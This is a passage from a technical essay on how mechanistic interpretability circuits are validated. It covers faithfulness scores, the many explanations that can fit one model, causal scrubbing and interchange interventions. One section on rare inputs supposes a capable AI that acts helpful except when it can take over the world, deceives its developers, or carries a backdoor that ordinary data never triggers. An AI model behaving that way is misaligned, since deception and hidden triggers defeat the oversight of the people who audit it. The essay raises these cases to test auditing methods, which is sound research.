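All of these results use Q to judge which circuit is better, but Q is itself an output score measured under ablation, so it has the same two weaknesses as F. A circuit can match the model's answers by another route, and resampling can distort the circuit's inputs. The reliance on Q matters most for the figures under mean and zero ablation. If F under zero ablation disagrees with Q under resampling, part of the reason may be that the two ablations measure different things, as in Miller and colleagues' experiments, and Q is not necessarily the more accurate score. The 18.0% is easier to interpret because both measurements use resampling.

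Some evidence suggests that Q tracks the mechanism. Replacing three-quarters of the connections in Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered its agreement with the model from 99.0% to an average of 47.7%, and large replacements had similar effects on most of the other tasks. But like F, Q is more reliable for rejecting bad circuits than for choosing among good ones. The published circuit for Python documentation matched only 34% of the model's answers, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did better on average.

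The *InterpBench* tasks show the limit most clearly because their mechanisms are known. On nine of the ten tasks, EAP-IG's circuits had a higher average Q than the known circuit, and on the tenth they tied. The differences were mostly under two points, and the circuits may share many connections. Even so, a researcher who chose circuits by held-out agreement instead of KL divergence would usually not have chosen the known circuit.

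## How many different circuits pass the same test

In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the known circuits usually scored a point or two lower than the circuits found by a search. Sometimes several different circuits score perfectly, so the score can't be used to choose between them. A search returns only one of these circuits, and you can't tell from its score that there were others.

### Two copies of one input

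*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a nearly minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The network therefore always outputs X, and either copy alone is enough to produce that output. Wang and colleagues' two parallel circuits feeding an OR have the same structure.

There are four possible circuits: A alone, B alone, both, or neither. If a researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with zero, the first three still output X, so they all get a perfect faithfulness score. The empty circuit fails because it outputs 0 when X is 1.

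Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help. It rules out the circuit with both copies, the only one that describes the whole mechanism, and leaves A and B tied. Swapping the labels A and B would leave the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the two alike can break the tie.

A researcher can tell the candidate circuits apart by changing one component at a time and checking whether each circuit responds as the model does. Changing a component that a circuit omits has no effect on that circuit's output.

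| Circuit | Ordinary run | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | X | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | X | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both copies matches the model in every column. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also rule out A alone and B alone.

Adding interventions to the test can shrink the set of circuits that match the model perfectly, but never enlarge it. The example is easy because the researcher already knows where the two copies are. In a large network, a second pathway may work only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who can't separate the candidates report all of them. In this example, they would report that either copy is enough, instead of naming only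 one of A and B.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

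A circuit says only which neurons matter, so the next step was to work out what each neuron computes. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler logic:

- one input or the other, but not both;
- the first input without the second, or the second without the first.

For each neuron in a perfect circuit, Méloux and colleagues listed every logic gate consistent with its activations, given what the neurons before it computed. They found an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

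They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with ones from a run on another input and checked whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, in a total of 159 different places in the network.

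The total of 45,543 overstates the problem because it counts two explanations separately even if they differ by a single neuron. The two algorithms are more troubling. Interventions singled out the right circuit in the OR example, but here two different accounts both passed a test based on interventions. This is probably because the test changes only the neurons named in an account. It checks whether the account correctly predicts the effects of changing those neurons, and a rival account can do equally well with a different set of neurons.

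Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number found by starting with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit-first number is an undercount because Méloux and colleagues could check only the sparser circuits. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which has to use its components for many tasks, allows fewer alternative explanations than a network that computes only XOR.

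Counting every circuit that reproduces a model's answers is impossible in a language model, but a partial count in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones found 3,209 such circuits in the last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### One model under 15,840 settings

Multiple explanations become a practical problem when someone has to rely on one of them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale (2026) asks in *Explanation Multiplicity* whether two competent analysts who studied the same model with the same software would file compatible accounts.

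Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance and then searched for circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small under every combination of:

- seven search objectives;
- seven ablation methods, with four kinds of corrupted prompt for the five methods that use one;
- four evaluation scores;
- three thresholds for circuit size;
- two prompt formats;
- five random samples of prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation. Every run with one search objective crashed, which left 15,840 of the planned 18,480 settings. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement for the documentation. The statement gives the part of the model where the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed).

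The main result is the percentage of pairs of settings that lead to different statements:

disagreement = 1 − (pairs with the same statement / all pairs)

Disagreement is the share of pairs of statements that differ. If ten analysts file statements, and five file one version, three another and two a third, then 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 of the 45 pairs match, so the disagreement is 69%. In Mahale's study it was 73.2%, and the maximum with nine kinds of statement is about 89%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the settings. The next most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a statement should be filed only if a large enough share of defensible settings produces it, and even the loosest version of this rule requires 80%.

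The circuits themselves had little in common. The median pair shared 4% of their connections.

Agreeing on a single setting would not solve the problem:

| Held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation score | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with statements about layers only | 27.1% |

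Circuit size makes by far the largest difference, though analysts don't set it directly because it results from their other choices. It also distorts the comparison with chance. Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones and turned them into statements too. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the random ones disagreed 42.3% of the time and the real ones 27.5%, so the searches do better than chance. Across all sizes, the random circuits disagreed less than the real ones, at 67.7%, because every random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model and so produces the same statement.

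The 27.5% figure averages very different results across circuit sizes. Real circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections never disagreed with others of their size, but at every smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. The average therefore understates disagreement among the smaller circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to study.

A stronger objection to the study is that many of its circuits are poor explanations by any standard. A third of them have only ten connections, out of about 32,500 in the model. Accuracy was 51% for the smallest circuits, roughly the same as guessing between two names, and reached 95% only for the largest. One reason is that over half of the circuits qualified on comprehensiveness, which is high when removing a circuit does damage. Searches using that score produced an acceptable circuit in all but 13 of 3,960 settings, while those using sufficiency,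 which measures how well a circuit works alone, produced one in 877. An analyst who checked whether a circuit could do the task would have discarded many of these before reporting any. The 73.2% is therefore better evidence of what the software will return than of how much careful analysts would disagree.

The study also covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M.

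### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou and colleagues also found circuits that looked different, but concluded that the differences hardly mattered. In their copying task, a sequence of unrelated words partly repeats, and the model has to supply the next word from the first occurrence. They varied only the words, drawing them from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three samples of prompts for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

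In every model, circuits for the same word-frequency band overlapped more than circuits for different bands, but only by one to three percentage points. In the largest model, less than a sixth of all the connections in any circuit appeared in all five conditions. At first sight, these results suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

Makou and colleagues then tested what the differences did by starting with the connections common to all conditions and adding those they classed as specific to one band. The average gain on the other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the band itself, whereas specialised connections should mainly help with words from their own band. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' performance. Circuits for the same band also varied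 between samples. In the largest model, only 21–27% of their connections appeared in all three samples' circuits, yet each circuit did about as well on the other samples' prompts as on its own.

Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In all six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

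The copying circuits are not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of what the others contained. The pattern mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement.

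They also show that a coarser test would have hidden the variation. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the shared core, instead of only the selected connections, raises accuracy by between 22 and 85 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' original test of whole heads was similarly lenient.

Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search method, ablation and threshold fixed for each model, while Mahale changed the method and kept the task fixed. The circuits also differ in quality. Every circuit in Makou and colleagues' four larger models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Both results could be right, because the studies measure different things, and two circuits can do the same job but lead to different statements about which layers matter.

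Mahale rejects this reconciliation, on the grounds that circuits that did the same job would get the same prompts right. Pairs of Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.015:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts, and kappa will be 0. A kappa of 0.015 therefore means that knowing which prompts one circuit gets right barely helps predict which ones another will get right.

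Mahale's standard may be too strict, because Makou and colleagues' circuits might also fail it, despite transferring so well. In the four larger models, those circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts, and their average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. Circuits with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on roughly 79–92%. Unrelated mistakes could come from different mechanisms, but they could also come from the disruption that ablation causes, which will vary with the connections removed. The intact models provide better evidence that the bands share a mechanism. When Makou and colleagues moved activations from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another, the four larger models gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

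Even if Makou and colleagues are right, the problem for technical documentation remains. If many circuits do the same job equally well, a statement based on one of them describes whichever one the search happened to find.

### Rewording the task

Changing the words left the copying mechanism intact, but changing the form of the prompt often alters the mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants changed the difficulty, for example by introducing three people instead of two in the indirect-object task. Others changed the syntax, such as from active to passive, or replaced names with single letters. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections, then tested that circuit on other variants of the same task.

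One study compared the circuits for 136 pairs of task variants across GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, the prompt lists objects and the boxes that contain them, and the model has to say what is in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the logit difference on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

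The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. A failure in only one direction could mean that one variant needs everything the other needs plus something more, as a variant with a third name plausibly would. Some failures may also come from using EAP-IG, which produced much weaker circuits than ACDC in Makou and colleagues' experiments. A circuit that barely works on its own prompts may fail on others because it lacks a few connections that both variants use.

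A good score on a mixed set of prompts doesn't show that there is only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by combining two unrelated tasks, addition and the question about boxes, in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92% | −17% |
| Boxes | 12% | 60% |
| Half of each | 92% | 70% |

Almost all (98%) of the third circuit's connections came from the circuits for the separate tasks, even though it looks like a mechanism for both. A researcher who had treated these prompts as one task would have reported a faithful circuit and then tried to explain it as one algorithm.

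Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each, before searching for circuits. In tests on mixtures of tasks, the groups never combined examples from different tasks. Within a task, the grouping mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, and the circuits for the resulting groups clearly covered different variants in four of them. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping. It suggests where mechanisms may differ, but each suggestion still needs a transfer test.

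Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from similar evidence. They looked for a circuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Because people can phrase a task in any number of ways, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Interventions based on a known circuit might then fail on unfamiliar wording.

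Their evidence is weaker than Rai and colleagues' because it relies mainly on overlap. Makou and colleagues' circuits also overlapped little and still transferred. In Rai and colleagues' data, overlap barely distinguished pairs that transferred in both directions (median 54%) from pairs that transferred in only one (median 55%).

One possible remedy is to train models whose weights are mostly zero, since these tend to have smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues found that, in such models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of non-zero weights fell. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, which suggests that the models were reusing the same parts across tasks and had not necessarily developed one algorithm per task.

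Some variation between runs comes from the search method and is easier to reduce. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a connection's activation by an average gradient. Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, splits the path from the corrupted input to the clean one into steps, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step, and adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and by 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0:

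EAP-IG: (4 + 1) × (1 + 0) / 2 = 2.5

CEAP: 4 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4

The activation's contribution to the score is 4, so CEAP's estimate is right and EAP-IG's is too low. When Wu and colleagues repeated each search on fresh samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits from CEAP overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG did, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

They think a third kind of variation, in a circuit's scores from prompt to prompt, is mostly harmless. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections had an error 0.27 times the model's effect, while a larger circuit had an error about 80 times that effect. The model's effect on such prompts is close to zero, so dividing by it inflates the error, as in Miller and colleagues' percentages. The prompts with the worst scores tended to have smaller errors before this division.

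### Comparing a circuit with chance

If so many circuits can score well, a high score means little until researchers know how often it would arise without any real mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

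If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper applies this test to probes that use the activations of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT, because a random network still preserves a lot of information about which words are in the review. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing might have concluded that BERT had learned to represent sentiment in every layer.

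For circuits, the nearest existing approach comes from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They propose three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit is as likely to outperform the full model on a prompt as the model is to outperform the circuit.
- **Independence:** Once the circuit is ablated, the performance of the remaining network is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
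- **Minimality:** Removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a random connection that the researchers had added to it.

They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits that programmers had built into a model met the tests' criteria, while those that researchers had found in trained models, including Wang and colleagues', met them to varying degrees. Two looser tests check only whether the circuit does better than random circuits and whether removing it does more damage than removing random ones.

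The strict tests assume that a model has only one mechanism for the task. In the network with two copies of X, the circuit containing only A passes equivalence but fails independence, because B still gives the right answer after A is removed. The circuit with both copies passes those two tests but fails minimality, because removing either copy changes nothing. No circuit passes all three, even though the mechanism is completely known. When a circuit from a trained model fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong parts, or the model may have more than one way of doing the task.

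## Causal scrubbing as a test of the whole explanation

Shi and colleagues' tests check whether a circuit contains the right connections, but not whether researchers have correctly described what its components do. For example, Wang and colleagues describe the duplicate-token heads as signalling that a name has occurred twice. Their circuit would still have recovered 87% of the logit difference if this description were wrong, because ablating everything outside a circuit doesn't test descriptions of the components inside it. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a method that tests the choice of components and their descriptions together.

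### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as two graphs and a mapping between them. One graph shows the model's computation, divided into convenient parts. The other shows a simple algorithm that the model supposedly carries out. The mapping pairs each step of the algorithm with a part of the model, and any unpaired part is irrelevant according to the hypothesis.

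If a component computes only whether a number is greater than 3, its activations for 5 and 8 should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing makes as many such swaps as the hypothesis allows:

1. Choose a reference input at random and keep its correct answer for scoring.
2. Start with the component that gives the model's answer. Choose another input at random for which the matching step of the algorithm has the same value.
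3. Move back to the components that feed into it. For each one, choose a further input for which its own step has the same value as on the input just chosen. Continue back to the start of the model.
4. Give irrelevant parts their activations from an input chosen without any restriction.
5. Compute the model's answer from all these activations and measure the loss against the reference input's correct answer. Repeat many times and take the average.

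This average is the scrubbed loss. If the hypothesis is right, every swap is harmless and the scrubbed loss should be about the same as the model's ordinary loss.

A made-up model receives three dice rolls and always correctly identifies whether the first or second is greater than 3. Component A checks whether the first roll is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Two researchers describe B and D correctly and agree that the third roll is irrelevant, but one thinks A checks whether the first roll is greater than 3 and the other thinks it checks whether the roll is even.

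Suppose the rolls are 6, 2 and 5, so the right answer is "yes". Under the correct hypothesis, no permitted swap changes that answer. Under the incorrect hypothesis, 6 and 2 are equivalent because both are even, so A's activation can come from an input whose first roll is 2. If B's activation still reflects a low second roll, both checks fail and the model answers "no". Over all possible rolls, the scrubbed model is wrong 0% of the time under the correct hypothesis and 26% of the time under the incorrect one.

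The result depends on the data. If the dice only showed 1, 3, 4 or 6, every even roll would be greater than 3 and every odd roll would not, so both hypotheses would allow the same swaps and pass. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It also can't test a swap if no other input in the data has the required property, which often happens when a hypothesis refers to particular names at particular positions in a long text.

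### The percentage of loss recovered

Redwood Research converts the scrubbed loss into a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

The baseline is the loss after randomly shuffling the model's outputs across inputs. In the dice example, 75% of answers are "yes", so a shuffled answer is wrong 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the correct hypothesis recovers 100% and the incorrect one recovers (0.375 − 0.259) / 0.375 = 31%.

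Shuffling the model's outputs corresponds to the hypothesis that they are unrelated to its inputs, which is where a researcher with no explanation would start. This baseline gives a confident model a high loss, because the shuffled outputs are just as confident but often wrong. Ignoring the input and always predicting the overall frequency of each answer would give a lower loss.

The formula compares two average losses and doesn't measure other differences between the outputs of the original and scrubbed models. The researchers chose this because part of a model's behaviour may be noise. To match the full distribution of outputs, a hypothesis would have to explain the noise too. By that standard, researchers would even have to explain the outputs of a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting.

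### Balancing brackets

The researchers tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. For example, "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is not, even though it has two brackets of each kind. On random strings, 26% of which were balanced, the model was 99.99% accurate and had a loss of 0.0003. An earlier study of the model had suggested that it makes two checks:

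- **Count:** The string contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
- **Depth:** Reading from right to left, opening brackets never outnumber closing ones.

The researchers started with a hypothesis about three attention heads, then corrected it and added detail.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads check the count and one checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
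| The count heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| With the first-bracket check, and the count traced to an early head | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| With the first-bracket check, and the depth checked separately at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a more accurate description of the depth check | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| The count traced to the early head, and the more accurate depth check | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
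| Shuffled answers (baseline) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

More detailed hypotheses generally scored lower because they allow more swaps, and each swap can expose a mistake. The most detailed hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 strings in a single run. The depth head also responds to a sign of imbalance at any position, so one bad swap can make a balanced string look unbalanced. When the researchers first split the depth check by position, the loss on balanced strings was 3.61.

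A recovery of 72% sounds respectable, but the researchers later pointed out that the corresponding loss of 1.22 is worse than that of a constant guess. Someone who gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of:

−(0.26 × log 0.26 + 0.74 × log 0.74) = 0.573

The note reports the result as 80% in one place and 72% in another. The original results and the formula both give 72%. By the same formula, the constant guess recovers (4.30 − 0.573) / 4.30 = 87% of the loss, even though it ignores the brackets. The hypotheses that scored 77% and 84% were therefore also worse than a constant guess, and those that scored 88% were only slightly better.

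The researchers still consider the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed model is as confident as the original, so it is penalised heavily for its mistakes, and they expect that adjusting its confidence would make it much better than the constant guess. Its accuracy supports them to some extent. It was right on 82% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". But an improvement of eight percentage points is a much weaker result than "72% recovered" suggests. One person replied to their note that nobody else should be expected to care about such a score without a thorough justification.

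The harsh baseline also shrinks the differences between hypotheses' scores. When the researchers replaced the early head's activations with ones from random strings, treating the head as irrelevant to the count check, the score fell only from 88% to 84%. The first hypothesis left out the check on the first bracket, but its 88% score gave no sign of the omission. The researchers already knew about this check from their earlier work.

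Causal scrubbing was more informative about induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. On text where induction was likely to help, the standard account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then revised the account to let the induction heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more information from the first layer, and to treat three first-layer heads separately. The score rose to 86%. The low first score showed that the simple account left out a lot, but the 86% has the same problem of interpretation as the bracket results.

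A few months later, one of the researchers wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what these percentages meant. They couldn't tell whether an explanation with a middling score was mostly right with a few details missing, or too incomplete to be useful.

### False hypotheses that pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew exactly. The score worked as intended on one program, which added four digits in a fixed order. They scored 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the digits could be added. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of 0, as did the order that swapped only the first two digits, since that swap doesn't change any intermediate total. The other orders had higher losses, which rose with the number of intermediate totals the hypothesis got wrong.

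It failed on a program that makes mistakes. This program adds a list of numbers, the last of which is always −1 or +1, and then wrongly adds 2, so its answer is always off by 2. A false hypothesis says that the program ignores the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random:

- In half of the cases, the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2.
- In a quarter, −1 replaces +1, which cancels the unwanted 2 and reduces the error to 0.
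- In a quarter, +1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4.

The average error is still 2, and the shuffled baseline is 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This cancellation can happen only when the model has room to improve, so Scheurer and colleagues advise particular caution with models that perform poorly on the task.

They recommend looking at the loss on each example, and Redwood's researchers had begun to do the same. This works here because scrubbing lowers the average error from 2 to 1 for lists ending in +1 and raises it from 2 to 3 for lists ending in −1, so comparing the two losses example by example gives an average difference of 1 instead of 0. A commenter noted that opposite errors could still cancel within a single example, though this seems less likely in practice.

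Another commenter proposed comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's, for example by KL divergence. The reply repeated Redwood's argument that a hypothesis shouldn't score lower for failing to reproduce noise, whether that is random interference or behaviour that doesn't affect the model's average performance. The commenter answered that such behaviour might matter a great deal on new data. This objection seems right if explanations are meant to help predict behaviour on new data, which the reply gave as a reason for wanting them. Average loss is a reasonable measure if the aim is only to explain why a model does well on a fixed set of examples.

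A vague hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and a hypothesis with the single step "x is greater than y". For positive numbers the two comparisons always agree, so the scrubbed loss was 0, although the program never compares x and y directly. Causal scrubbing tests whether each step in the hypothesis has the right result, not how the model computes it. To test whether a model calculates the reciprocals, a researcher has to include them in the hypothesis as separate steps.

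Scrubbing can also give a model information it doesn't have. Redwood's researchers imagine a model that has to guess a bit, 0 or 1, that it can't work out. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Suppose we wrongly hypothesise that the model gives the right answer in hard rounds. If the right answer in a hard round is 1, scrubbing can replace the model's output with one from an easy round in which it happened to guess 1. This happens half the time, so the average score in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5. In a more complicated model, a false gain like this could hide the damage from another mistake in the hypothesis. Leaving out parts that work against the behaviour, such as Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, can also inflate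 the score.

As a remedy, Redwood's researchers propose letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis that forbid some of the swaps, choosing the details that change the score most. If no addition changes it much, the hypothesis probably includes everything that matters. In the bracket experiments, for example, the score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers divided the depth head's input at each position into several parts and drew them from different strings. They concluded that mixing the parts had merely diluted signs of imbalance that the hypothesis didn't account for. An adversary could require all the parts to come from the same string, which would return the score to 77%. However, the remedy is incomplete because the researchers don't know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model in incompatible ways.

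### Interchange interventions

Interchange interventions also test what each component computes, but with swaps that should change the answer. The experimenter replaces a component's activation with the one from a second input, makes the same replacement in the proposed algorithm, and checks whether the model's output matches the algorithm's. Méloux and colleagues used these interventions in their search for XOR algorithms.

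In the dice example, suppose the first two rolls are 6 and 2, and we replace A's activation with the one from an input whose first roll is 2. The model's answer changes to "no". The algorithm that checks whether the first roll is greater than 3 also gives "no", but the one that checks whether it is even gives "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps on which the model and the algorithm give the same answer. For random swaps of A, it is 100% for the correct hypothesis and 83% for the incorrect one.

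The underlying theory is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a model if changing the model and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers used an early version of the theory in 2020 to study how language models handle negation, and Geiger and colleagues later developed it from work by Beckers and Halpern.

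*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each approach accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. For example, under the hypothesis that every component carries the whole input, no two different inputs are equivalent, so causal scrubbing can't make any swaps and the hypothesis passes automatically. Interchange interventions can reject it because they don't need equivalent inputs. But causal scrubbing is stricter in some cases, because it gives each path through the model its own inputs, which creates combinations that ordinary interchange interventions can't produce. The computation this requires can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

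Both tests compare only final outputs, so a hypothesis can pass even if it includes invented steps that don't affect the output. Full causal abstraction would also compare the intermediate values, but researchers would need to specify how each activation translates into a value in the algorithm.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats scores of both kinds as averages over a stated set of inputs and interventions, so their uncertainty can be calculated. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple bound guarantees a margin of error of 0.05 with 95% confidence after 738 independent tests, if the experimenter fixes that number in advance. Other bounds remain valid when the experimenter checks the results along the way or samples likely failures more often, provided that the calculation corrects for the oversampling. The result still depends on the chosen interventions. A hypothesis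 that holds when each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped may fail when the chance is 50%.

### High scores and rare inputs

Average loss, even perfectly measured, is a poor test of an explanation on inputs that seldom or never occur in the data. One critic of explained loss imagines a highly capable AI system that behaves as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to take over the world. The explanation "it behaves as a helpful assistant" would account for all of the loss on ordinary data but miss the behaviour that matters most. In a less extreme case, an explanation that fails on one input in a million, adding 10 to the loss there, would raise the average loss by 0.00001. With the baseline from the bracket experiment, it would still recover more than 99.999% of the loss.

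Defenders of the measure replied that this explanation describes only the system's behaviour. They argued that an understandable explanation of its mechanism that recovered 99.9% of the loss would probably have to cover the system's main reasoning. If the system was deceiving its developers, it would probably reason about that on many ordinary inputs, so the explanation would reveal it. But they accepted that the remaining 0.1% could be crucial, and that someone could have planted a backdoor that ordinary data never triggers. Their argument also requires a far better explanation than any that Redwood tested.

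Some researchers worry that causal scrubbing sets too high a standard for accepting a circuit. A defender of the method answered that it only works out what a hypothesis predicts. If a researcher hypothesizes that certain activations are interchangeable, but swapping them ruins the model's performance, the hypothesis is at least partly wrong. This is a good reply to the complaint that the test is unfair, but it doesn't settle how much error researchers should tolerate.

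*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate circuits. But Buck Shlegeris, who helped create causal scrubbing, wrote in a retrospective comment that he thought few researchers had built on it, partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. He believes the explanations are bad. A reply pointed out that others had used the method successfully on very small models. Shlegeris saw the main result as negative, because the low scores helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and would rather judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks.

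## Scoring an explanation by what it proves or makes possible

Researchers who distrust percentages of loss recovered can instead judge an explanation by what it helps them do. Shlegeris asks whether it helps with a practical task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy, then score it by how high the bound is and how little computation the proof takes.

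### Proving that a model finds the largest number

They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP layers. The average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as a 38.

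A proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes a model's weights and calculates a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues then measure:

tightness = accuracy proved / true accuracy

length = number of arithmetic operations the program needs

Their 2024 post, also called *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, explains that it is easy to do well on either measurement alone. Proving that a model's accuracy is at least 0% doesn't require looking at the model. Running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, but this brute-force proof is long and contains no explanation. Running it on half of the inputs would prove a bound of about 50% with half the computation. An explanation has value if it allows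 a better bound than this method for the same computation, or the same bound with less.

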